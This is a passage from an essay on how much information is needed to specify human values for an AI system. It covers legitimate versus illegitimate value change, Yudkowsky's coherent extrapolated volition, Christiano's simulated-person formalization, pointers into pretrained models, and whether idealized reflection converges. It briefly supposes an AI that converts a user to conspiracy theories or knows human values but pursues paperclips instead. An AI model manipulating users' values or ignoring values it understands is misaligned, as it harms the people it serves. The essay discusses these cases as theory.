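Most writers on the subject want to accept some changes in people's values and reject others. Treating all influence as illegitimate might avoid these problems, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and many people approve of that. Accepting every change would be no better, since it would mean approving of Bob's conversion.

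The easiest case is someone who learns more about what they already wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes this from a change in values. If Ana tries the cello and finds that she dislikes practicing, her underlying preferences may not have changed, in which case a system can keep them as its target. Her underlying preferences could also change through drift, a deliberate decision or a transforming experience. The paper argues that avoiding bad changes of this kind requires a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

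Bob's ratings alone cannot provide it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and no nudge at 10. One nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and no nudge at −100. The ratings and the way actions change her cognitive state are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob. A procedure that uses only the ratings and these transitions cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot match both judgments.

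Adding facts that the model leaves out would separate the cases, for instance that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is good for Diana. But someone has to decide which facts to add and how much they matter, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant ones in practice. People can also disagree about the verdicts themselves, since nudging Diana when she has asked for peace may be paternalistic.

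Kanwal and Tran propose a fuller test with five standards. Change in people's values should be coherent, be something they endorse on reflection, rest on accurate beliefs, limit manipulation and leave them more capable under uncertainty. These standards are sensible, but they are value judgments and can conflict. Ranking them takes about 7 bits, though explaining to a machine what counts as manipulation would presumably take far more.

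Even endorsement is ambiguous, because Bob rejects his conversion beforehand and endorses it afterward. If only the later view counts, a sufficiently persuasive system can make any change legitimate. If only the earlier view counts, a person who now approves of a prejudice can never legitimately outgrow it. If both must agree, the test will block many changes that people are later glad of. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values, but someone would have to set the weights. A separate 16-bit weight for each of 80 years takes 1,280 bits, while "count every year equally" takes a few words, and the two weightings could lead to different recommendations about how to live.

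The model by Tomašev and his co-authors also contains such a judgment. It scores people's values by how close they are to E, the values best suited to current conditions, so changes toward E raise the score and resistance lowers it. The researchers say they are not making an ethical claim, and they acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. But a developer who used the score as a target would be making an ethical claim.

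A count of the values that a system should follow therefore has to include the test of legitimacy:

K(accepted values at t given values at the start) ≤ K(rule) + log2 t + K(events) + K(test) + c.

People often need no general theory to help friends whose wishes are changing, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. The test may be short, because a reader who already has ordinary human judgment might need only a brief instruction. But two brief instructions can lead to different values, and the survey data don't show which to use.

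People's standards for judging change can also change. On the survey's scale from 0 to 1, Australians' acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74. The first respondents might have called this a decline, while the latest might call it progress. A test that relies on people's own standards must therefore also specify the date of those standards.

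## Defining values by pointing instead of listing

A developer could avoid settling such questions by using indirect specification, which means telling an AI system how to find people's values instead of what they are. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes one version, which specifies values by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

Pointing to something can take far fewer words than describing it. "The number on the card in my wallet" is equally short whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand, but it only helps a friend who can look in the wallet. Let w be whatever the definition points into, such as a brain or a library. Then

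K(values given w) ≤ K(pointer) + c,

K(values) ≤ K(w) + K(pointer) + c.

A reader who already has w needs only the pointer. Any other reader also needs w, which usually contains a great deal besides values, so pointing may take more bits than listing the values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known indirect specification is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

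To work out Fred's volition, one has to predict what a changed version of him would choose. With the boxes, the only change is that he learns one fact. The change would be much larger if the question were what a superintelligent AI should do, because Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would make this kind of prediction for all of humankind and act on the result. He called the target humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and defined it as what we would wish under eight conditions:

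- if we "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is
- if we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. His volition does not include killing Steve.
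- if we "had grown up farther together", because people influence each other as they develop
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". If nobody can predict what humanity would decide, the AI should leave the options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". This is not a majority vote, and a weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
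- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that the prediction uses only the desires that people would want it to use
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives several reasons for preferring a procedure to a list of values. Frankena's list has dozens of items and is still incomplete, and the only way to complete it is to study human minds. A list also preserves its authors' mistakes. If the ancient Greeks had written one for a superintelligence, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. People may also agree more easily on a procedure. Two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million would both reject a compromise figure, but they could agree on an experiment to measure it.

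The definition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. That is less than a third of the 8,530 bits for a patternless ranking of 1,000 outcomes, but the definition only summarizes a procedure that nobody has written. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "the dynamic" and warns that labeling a process doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition. Someone could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it replaced Fred, the person in his example, with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves.

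The dynamic would also need settings that the essay describes only roughly. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about something specific, and wishes that people today could not understand should carry less weight. Suppose our distant successors would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes but not urging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Somebody still has to choose a threshold for such cases, even though writing it down takes perhaps 16 bits.

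### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. He did think that his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. The discussion in *Formalizing value extrapolation* sets out the main steps:

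1. Record a large amount of data about one person's brain, for example from brain scans. Define H as the mathematical model of the brain that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. Define T as an ideal computer with no limits on time or memory. The mathematical definition of a Turing machine is enough.
3. Imagine that the simulated person, H, can use T for as long as necessary. H might first create a pleasant environment and some simulated colleagues, and then investigate what is worth wanting.
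4. Define U as the number that H eventually outputs. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

An AI can influence the result even though the calculation is fixed, because H can also use T to simulate the AI and base the number on what the AI does. The AI then gets a higher U by acting as H would want.

The AI can reason about U without calculating it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. We can still be sure that fewer than half the numbers below that limit are prime, because every prime except 2 is odd. An AI might similarly be confident that torturing people would lower U, without knowing what U is.

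*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that this definition leaves simulated people to do all the work of figuring out what humans value. It proposes that researchers instead identify the human decision procedure, idealize it by its own criteria and give the result to an AI. That would tell us much more about values, but it would require a theory that nobody has. Christiano's definition can leave the theory out because H is supposed to find it.

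### The four parts of an indirect definition

An indirect definition has to identify some people, describe their state or how to measure it, describe what happens next, and specify how to interpret the result. The two proposals divide these tasks differently.

| Part | CEV | H and T |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Humankind | One person |
| Their state | The AI examines or models people's minds | The definition includes the brain data |
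| The procedure | The unwritten dynamic | The person uses an unlimited computer |
| The output | Wishes that are strong, clear and shared | One number |

Identifying people takes few bits if the reader knows what a person is. Picking one person from a numbered list of everyone alive takes 33 bits, and "humankind" takes one word. But a machine that had only a physical description of the Earth would need a definition of a human being. It is also unclear whether "humankind" includes embryos or people who have died.

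Describing people's state looks cheap in CEV because the AI can obtain the information from the world. The developer only has to explain how to examine a brain, and the examination supplies the rest. Christiano's definition is pure mathematics, so it cannot point to a person in the world and has to contain the data. Since the data and a short search program together produce H,

K(H) ≤ K(brain data) + K(search) + c.

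The data therefore cannot be much simpler than H. Nobody knows K(H), but Landauer estimated an adult's memory at 2 × 10^9 bits, and Zador put the length of a list of the brain's connections at 3.7 × 10^15 bits. If K(H) is in that range, the definition is precise but very long, and nearly all of it is brain data.

The unlimited computer is the short part of the definition, because a few pages of mathematics can define it for a reader who knows nothing about people. Precautions would add length. The simulated person, H, might accidentally start a program that never finishes, so the definition could stop any program after, say, a million years. That limit can't apply to every program, though, because H may eventually need longer calculations. Commenters also worried that H might have a mental breakdown or put off the question forever to enjoy simulated pleasures.

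The description of CEV is short only if the reader can fill in the gaps. Yudkowsky concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. He suggests that developers might first have to build an AI that understands what people mean, then tell it to carry out CEV. The instruction could be brief, but the AI would already contain most of the information a full definition would need.

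Reading wishes from a brain is harder than reading a number from a computer's output. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* describes an attempt to define a goal that includes this harder step. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The system then looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses the person's behavior well and interprets the person charitably, which in philosophy means assuming as far as possible that the person is reasonable. Charity is one of the normative assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, cannot be inferred from behavior.

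### How computing power changes the length

With unlimited computing power, a reader could take the whole universe as w. The sender would describe the laws of physics and the initial conditions, and the reader would simulate everything that followed. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Picking out one cubic meter during one second therefore takes about 268 + 59 = 327 bits, so a few laws plus a location might be enough to find Maria.

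This works only if the laws and initial conditions determine what happens. If they allow many histories, the location must also specify which history is ours. A billion evenly balanced random events would add a billion bits. Tegmark's argument about the universe involves the same tradeoff. A reader who found Maria would still have only an arrangement of particles and would need to know which of its features are her values.

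No real reader could run this simulation, so it would need the values in a more usable form. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t(x), accounts for running time by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. K^t(x) never rises as t increases, and it equals K(x) once t is large enough.

Suppose a woman's ranking of 1,000 outcomes depends on how each one would turn out after a century. A 2,000-bit program can reproduce her ranking by simulating each outcome, which takes 10^12 steps per outcome, or 10^15 in total. If the reader has less time, the sender can run some of the simulations and send the results. The table assumes no shorter program or faster simulation exists.

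| Steps the reader can perform | What the sender provides | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | The program | 2,000 |
| 5 × 10^14 | The program and the positions of 500 outcomes | about 6,760 |
| Almost none | The full ranking | about 8,530 |

A reader that cannot run the simulations needs more than four times as many bits. If the reader had time for only 200 of them, sending the program would increase the total, because the program takes 2,000 bits and would save only about 1,245. Most of this difference would not show up in Levin's variant of complexity, which adds only about 50 bits for 10^15 steps, even if the reader cannot perform them.

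The physicist Charles Bennett approached the matter from the other side by asking how long an object takes to produce from a nearly minimal description. He called the answer its logical depth. At a margin of s bits,

depth_s(x) = the smallest t for which K^t(x) ≤ K(x) + s.

The woman's ranking has a depth of about 10^15 steps at a margin of 100 bits. At 4,800 bits, the depth is about half that, because the sender can include the results for 500 outcomes.

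In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett explains that he wanted to measure the kind of complexity found in objects that show evidence of a long causal history. A string of a million 1s is shallow by this measure because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest description is more or less the string itself, which takes little time to print. Human values could well be deep, since evolution and culture took a long time to produce them. If so, they could have a fairly short description that is useless without an enormous computer.

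AlphaZero learned to play better than any human from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, without studying human games. The trained model is far larger than a description of the rules and the algorithm. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero learned almost nothing by the usual measures of information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recreate the model from the rules. But a reader who cannot repeat the training would gain a great deal from receiving the model.

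They also discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can apply the rules directly, but one with less has to learn about the moving shapes that appear and how they interact. A usable description can therefore need concepts that aren't in the rules. Similarly, a description of values for a real AI would probably have to include concepts like promises and friendship, even though a simulation of every particle in Maria's brain would use neither.

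A short definition can also be impossible to use. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined replacing the brain data in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a code that identifies the data without revealing them. The definition would then describe a search through all possible data for a match to the hash. It would still define the same H mathematically, but an AI with a realistic computer could not recover the data, so it could not tell from the definition whether H would object to torture.

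Using a hash need not change the definition's length much. A code of n bits can distinguish at most 2^n sets of data, so identifying the right one takes about as many bits as the compressed data. Two definitions of equal length can therefore differ completely in what a real AI can learn from them. One answer in the discussion is that the AI could ask people or borrow their understanding of each other. The commenter doubted this, because nobody knows how to define "torture" for an AI that does not already have a usable model of a person.

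### Pointing to a concept in a trained model

A trained language model may already contain such a model of a person, in a form that an ordinary computer can use. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, makes some other tasks much shorter to specify. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started with random weights in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, their best program solved 1.1% of school mathematics problems. After pretraining, their best program solved 67.6% and was about 5 × 10^6 bits long, less than 0.01% of the model's size at 16 bits per parameter.

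If pretraining does the same for values, developers might have to supply only a pointer to them. A commenter made this argument in response to *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, in which Nayebi presents the lower bound on the communication needed for agreement. The commenter wrote that even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a model given the right pointer might be able to deduce nearly all of them from its pretraining data.

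Nayebi replied that pretraining does not get around the bound, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities. Constructing it means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, and the bits for that have to come from somewhere. The commenter agreed but said that 30 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) contain about 10^15 bits, more than the model can store, and that "some bits are in practice much cheaper than others."

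They are counting different terms of the same inequality:

K(values) ≤ K(model) + K(pointer) + c.

Nayebi counts what the whole process has to convey, including pretraining. The commenter counts K(values given model), which is at most about the length of the pointer. Both can be right, just as a library can take years to assemble although the shelf number of any book in it is short. For developers who already have a trained model, the commenter's figure is more useful. (The figure of 10^15 bits is generous. It comes to 33 bits per token, and naming one of 100,000 possible tokens takes only about 17.)

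Pretraining does not fully settle what "human values" refers to. To predict text, a model has to learn what people approve of, what they claim to approve of, what the law permits and what earns praise online. It can represent all of these without any indication of which one a developer means, so the developer still has to choose which one the pointer refers to.

A short pointer may also take a lot of evidence to find. Suppose two candidate concepts agree on 999 of every 1,000 cases. Choosing between them takes one bit, but a developer who labels random cases needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one where the concepts differ. A developer who knew where they differed could choose between them with one question. If they differ only in situations nobody has thought of, more random examples of familiar situations will not help.

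Pointing to values could still work well if the choice of what to point to is inexact. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* imagines that humans find the remains of an extinct alien civilization and want to bring the species back. They could train a language model on the aliens' writing and ask it how alien parents would react to each plan for raising the children. The author guesses that they would have a more than 50% chance of fairly quickly doing better than abusive alien parents. The humans would not need to share the aliens' values or write them all down.

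They would still need to want to help the aliens. A commenter on *Fragility of value vs LLMs* distinguishes understanding a value from having it. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could know exactly what people value and ignore it. A developer therefore has to find the concept in the model and also connect it to the system's choices. The instruction that connects them might be short, since one bit could separate "promote this" from "prevent this". But K(values given model) measures only the length of the shortest program that extracts the values from the model, so it is equally low whether or not the system acts on them.

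## Whether reflection leads to a single result

Christiano's simulated-person proposal and Yudkowsky's CEV both define values as the result of reflection. If every good way of reflecting led Maria to the same values, those values would be a fixed target, even if her desires conflict when the alarm rings. If different ways led to different values, the definition would cover several targets, and someone would have to pick one before counting its bits.

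### Values as the advice of an ideal self

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral claim is about how any ideal observer would react to something. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth's observer knows and perceives everything except moral facts, and Firth thought any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God." The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university.

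In 1986 Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for a particular person. He imagined a person, A, gaining full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about means and ends, and called this improved version A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). Zhuang retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him (*An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, 2025). A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so those are good for him.

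On this view, Maria's values could be a fixed target because what she would want under stated conditions seems to be a fact about her, even if her present desires conflict or rest on mistakes. As with other indirect definitions, a reader with unlimited computing power and a description of Maria would need only the procedure for constructing her ideal version and finding out what that version would advise. But the description of her values has a definite length only if the procedure is fixed and produces one answer.

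Railton asks what a person's fully informed self, A+, would want for the actual self, A, because the two may need different things. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who has tasted many fine wines and wants an expensive bottle for himself, but knows that it would be wasted on his actual self. Shemmer points out that the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for his actual self instead. The theory would become circular if that standard were good will, which seems the natural choice, because having good will toward someone means wanting what is good for them, and the theory is supposed to define what is good for them.

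### Why a subjectivist would idealize

People who hold this view are usually subjectivists, who think that things are good for Maria because of her own desires. David Enoch's paper *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why they don't simply use the desires she has. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to change the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Enoch argues that, in the same way, if Maria's desires determine what is good for her, there is no reason to improve them first, unless the subjectivist secretly believes in a right answer that the improved desires would track.

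Sobel replies that there is something to track, namely what each option would really be like. Someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it wants what she imagines, not the thing itself. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might vary the order of the flavors and have her cleanse her palate between them, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever she tries first. The tester needs no view about which flavor the person ought to prefer.

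This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only giving people accurate information. It also works best when experience doesn't change a person's tastes. Toothpaste affects the taste of whichever flavor comes first, so varying the order removes an error. But if trying licorice first gave her a lasting love of it, she could know exactly what every flavor was like and still have a favorite that depended on the order.

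### Whether one mind could compare all its possible lives

Sobel had raised a related problem fifteen years earlier. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) calls the full-information approach "unworkable". To compare all the lives open to Maria, her adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways the adviser might do this. She could live the lives one after another, but each would change how she experiences the next. For example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a first kiss would be like. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then she would have a series of verdicts from different points of view, with no obvious way to combine them when they disagree.

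Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness changes who the chooser is, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, writes that to appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

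Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. The adviser has to feel the discomfort that blunt remarks cause in order to understand it, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by her advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover wants her to. Zhuang gives a recent version of this problem. Suppose a man's ideal self wants him to go to a music festival. If that is because he already loves music, his present tastes explain why the advice matters to him. If it is because he would come to love music after enough exposure, it's unclear why that matters to him now, when he doesn't care for music.

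Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible, and that the objection disappears if the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. According to *Against utilitarianism*, other defenders have argued that the adviser could assess a life without living it, or could compare lives in pairs and use a points system to break ties. These replies may answer the objection, but each adds to the description of the procedure. Limiting the adviser to what Maria is capable of knowing requires specifying the conditions under which she could know it, and a points system is an aggregation rule, like the rules for combining different people's preferences.

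A commenter on the summary suggested accepting the disagreement. If some equally well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This view is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that a person's values form a single target.

### Three ways to fix the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes that ideal advisers are possible and asks which one has authority. He assumes that people, unlike a machine with a built-in goal, have nothing one could inspect to confirm that an improvement had left their values unchanged. Idealization is supposed to turn tangled values into something definite, so it cannot be judged by whether it preserved the original values.

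To show how much this matters, he imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" has a favorite world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe says the patterns compute something for which humans have no concept, a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. He warns that it would be a terrible mistake for the actual Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe can't, or he may have turned into an alien that merely started out as Joe.

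The same question arises if a novel contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. One could call the novel brainwashing or a source of insight, and she can already predict that she will call it insight if she reads it. So an accurate forecast, which is what Sobel wants idealization to provide, doesn't tell her whether her ideal self should read the book.

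Carlsmith considers three things that could settle such cases: the world, the person's actual attitudes and the person's idealized attitudes.

The best candidate for a procedure fixed by the world is full information, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn. One problem is path dependence, in which the result depends on the order of the steps. A man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics might take up Seneca and end up with quite different values than if he had met someone else. The same could be true of an ideal self that eventually reads every book, if the early books affect how it reads the later ones. Full information may also leave conflicts between values unresolved. If Maria can't work out from everything she knows now how to weigh ambition against care for her father, more facts may not help. Philosophers often recommend adjusting general principles and judgments about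 particular cases until they fit together, but the facts don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how reflection could settle without having only one possible result. Suppose Maria's ambition and her care for her father each start with one unit of weight. She considers a series of hard cases and decides each in favor of one value, with a probability equal to that value's share of the total weight. That value then gains a unit. After 1,000 cases, one more can move the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so she would feel that she had made up her mind. But ambition's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A copy of Maria who started in exactly the same state would probably settle somewhere else. Recording where she settled to the nearest percentage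 point takes about 6.6 bits, all of which come from chance during her reflection. Nobody knows whether real reflection works like this, but the model shows that growing stability within one course of reflection is no evidence that other courses would lead to the same result.

If the facts don't fix a procedure, the person's actual attitudes might. Maria could use whichever way of reflecting she already endorses. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about law and the cello, and telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by voting under the best rule. What she endorses may also vary with trivial things, such as the weather or what she ate for breakfast. If she is torn between four procedures, picking one takes two bits of information that her attitudes don't provide.

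Even a clear preference about procedures might not deserve so much authority. Suppose someone approves of a certain way of reflecting, then learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes. She could accept the result, or she could conclude that she was wrong about the procedure. A rule that follows her current preference doesn't allow the second response. Most idealizers would also reject someone's choice of a procedure that locks in his current beliefs before he can discover they are false. They would say he wouldn't choose it if he were better informed.

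The remaining candidate is the procedure that an idealized person would choose. As stated, this is circular, because one needs a procedure to know who the idealized person is. It could be made precise by requiring that a person who goes through the procedure ends up endorsing it. But bad procedures can pass this test too, just as Bob endorsed his conversion to conspiracy theories once it had happened. The test narrows the choice only if some candidates fail it. If 1,000 candidates all pass, choosing one still takes about ten bits of information.

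Ten copies of the person could, for example, check each step of reflection by thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and compares the exercise to a contest to name the largest number. Small numbers take little information to specify, but different ones could produce different values.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, some of a person's values come from choices she has not made yet, so a description of those values has nothing to match.

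### Evidence from people who reflect

No experiment can test ideal reflection, but some have tested whether expertise and extra thought keep people's judgments from depending on the order in which they see cases. Usually, some participants see case A before case B and others see B first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used cases that raise questions such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The order changed professional philosophers' judgments roughly as much as other people's. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward.

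A follow-up experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether reflection makes philosophers less influenced by the order and wording of cases. It used the trolley problem, about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and a puzzle about a deadly disease. In the classic form of the disease puzzle, the same outcome of a treatment for 600 people is described as either "save 200" or "400 die". Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers were no less subject to them than other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers'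 judgments.

These results fit path dependence, and the finding about principles matters most, because a principle adopted early can shape every later judgment. But a pause during a survey is very different from a thousand years of thought. The comparison is also between groups, so it gives only a minimum for how many people the order affects. If, hypothetically, 60% of people approved of an action in one order and 70% in the other, the order would change the answers of at least 10% of people, and the other 90% might answer the same way in either order.

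Ideal reflection should do better with the disease puzzle, since anyone who compares the two wordings can see that they describe the same choice. A person who saw this would realize that her two answers conflict, but she would still have to decide whether to keep the cautious one or the gamble. Different people, or different copies of one person, could therefore resolve the conflict differently.

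Deliberative polls can be used to study reflection in groups. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. If the participants' views move closer together, this is some evidence that shared information and discussion can reduce disagreement. It is weaker evidence that reflection leads to a single result, because all the participants had the same briefing. A more direct test would give separate groups the same materials in different orders and compare their final views. Even if those groups agreed, the test would show this only for one policy question and a few days of reflection.

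### What it costs to choose an endpoint

Suppose that m endpoints of Maria's reflection are equally good. For any one of them,

K(endpoint given person) ≤ K(procedures) + log2 m + c,

where K(procedures) is the length of a rule that says which ways of reflecting are acceptable. The log2 m bits name one endpoint on the list. Even for a reader who has Maria's full description and the rule, more than half of the endpoints take at least log2 m − 1 bits.

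Like the bits that choose an observer's conventions, the bits that choose among these endpoints contain no information about Maria. The endpoints all fit the facts about her equally well, so a developer could set each bit by coin toss without making a mistake.

The whole set can be cheaper to describe than a single member:

K(set given person) ≤ K(procedures) + c.

A reader with unlimited computing power can run every acceptable procedure and collect the results, so nobody has to specify an endpoint. The table shows how much information it takes to specify one in some made-up cases, assuming that two endpoints count as different only if they rank the same 1,000 outcomes differently.

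| Acceptable ways of reflecting | Largest possible number of endpoints | Bits to name one |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed procedure | 1 | 0 |
| With or without the egoist novel | 2 | 1 |
| The same ten experiences in any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| The same 100 experiences in any order | about 9 × 10^157 | 525 |
| Anything at all, including brainwashing | 1,000! | about 8,530 |

The middle rows are worst cases. If all that matters is whether one book comes before another, ten experiences still give only two endpoints, and one bit is enough to distinguish them. The set may also be less useful in practice than it looks, because running ten experiences in every order takes over three million simulations, and running 100 in every order is impossible.

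In the last row, the count no longer depends on Maria. If any change to her brain qualifies as reflection, every ranking is an endpoint, and the set can be described in a few words as "all rankings". Specifying a particular ranking then takes as many bits as it would for someone who had never heard of her, which is about 8,530 bits for a patternless ranking but very few for "the more paperclips the better". What she would value after reflection therefore has no definite information content until someone rules out some reflection procedures.

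### Disagreement among extrapolated selves

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2004. He expected that versions of Fred in different branches of a quantum universe, after years of education, would write different AI systems. His essay has three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted:

- Spread is unpredictability in what someone would want. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
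- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Galaxy Joe's mirrors are a clear example of long distance. Spread means that reflection has several possible endpoints, and here too the whole can take less information to describe than its parts. For example, writing "30%" once is enough to describe Fred's prospects, but recording what he turns out to want takes an average of 0.88 bits every day.

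Yudkowsky also saw that the wish to become a better person could either reduce or increase spread. It might reduce spread if a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would certainly move to Australia once he was nicer. But it might increase spread if he hasn't decided what kind of person to become and thousands of other decisions depend on that.

The procedure itself has the same problem, since CEV can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting definitions might all lead to one final version, or might fall into different "self-consistent attractors", each of them best by its own standard. This is Carlsmith's worry that self-approval is too easy to achieve. If no endpoint stood out, Yudkowsky would accept any that made a good place to live, and he observed that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could also change the distant future. That is sensible if the aim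 is a good outcome, but it means that the last log2 m bits of the count, which select one of m endpoints, may come from accidents like the bird's song rather than from human values.

When spread and muddle were high, he wanted the AI to ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. That single bit can stop a disaster, but it can't pick one endpoint out of a million. The judge might also be wrong, since most people from 1800 would have been horrified by much of what people in 2000 considered progress.

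### Convergence and partial agreement

The simplest reply to all these worries is that reflection might converge. Carlsmith grants that a wide range of procedures that avoid the obvious missteps could lead to roughly the same values. In that case m is 1, and the extra bits disappear. The order effects don't rule this out, because they concern people who have thought for only minutes. But no evidence supports it either, and Carlsmith guesses that the results would be fairly sensitive to starting conditions.

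A more modest reply is that the endpoints may agree on enough to settle some questions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about the mirrors. Ben-Moshe discusses a similar possibility for morality. The philosopher Thomas Carson pointed out that ideal observers might share attitudes on only some issues, and moral questions would then have universal answers only on those issues. Ben-Moshe's own theory builds on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator. In this theory, a universal standpoint rules out slavery and genocide but leaves each society some freedom over matters like politeness.

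CEV follows the same strategy when it acts only where people's wishes cohere. For the count this is a real improvement, because a reader who can produce all of Maria's endpoints can also work out what they share:

K(shared part given person) ≤ K(procedures) + c.

No log2 m term appears, so nobody has to pick an endpoint at random. But what the endpoints share depends on which procedures are acceptable. Adding a procedure can shrink the shared part but never enlarge it, and a single procedure that makes people love helium would remove the judgment that a universe of helium is bad. Excluding that procedure is easy to justify if we already know that loving helium is a mistake, but much harder if "mistake" means only what all the acceptable procedures reject.

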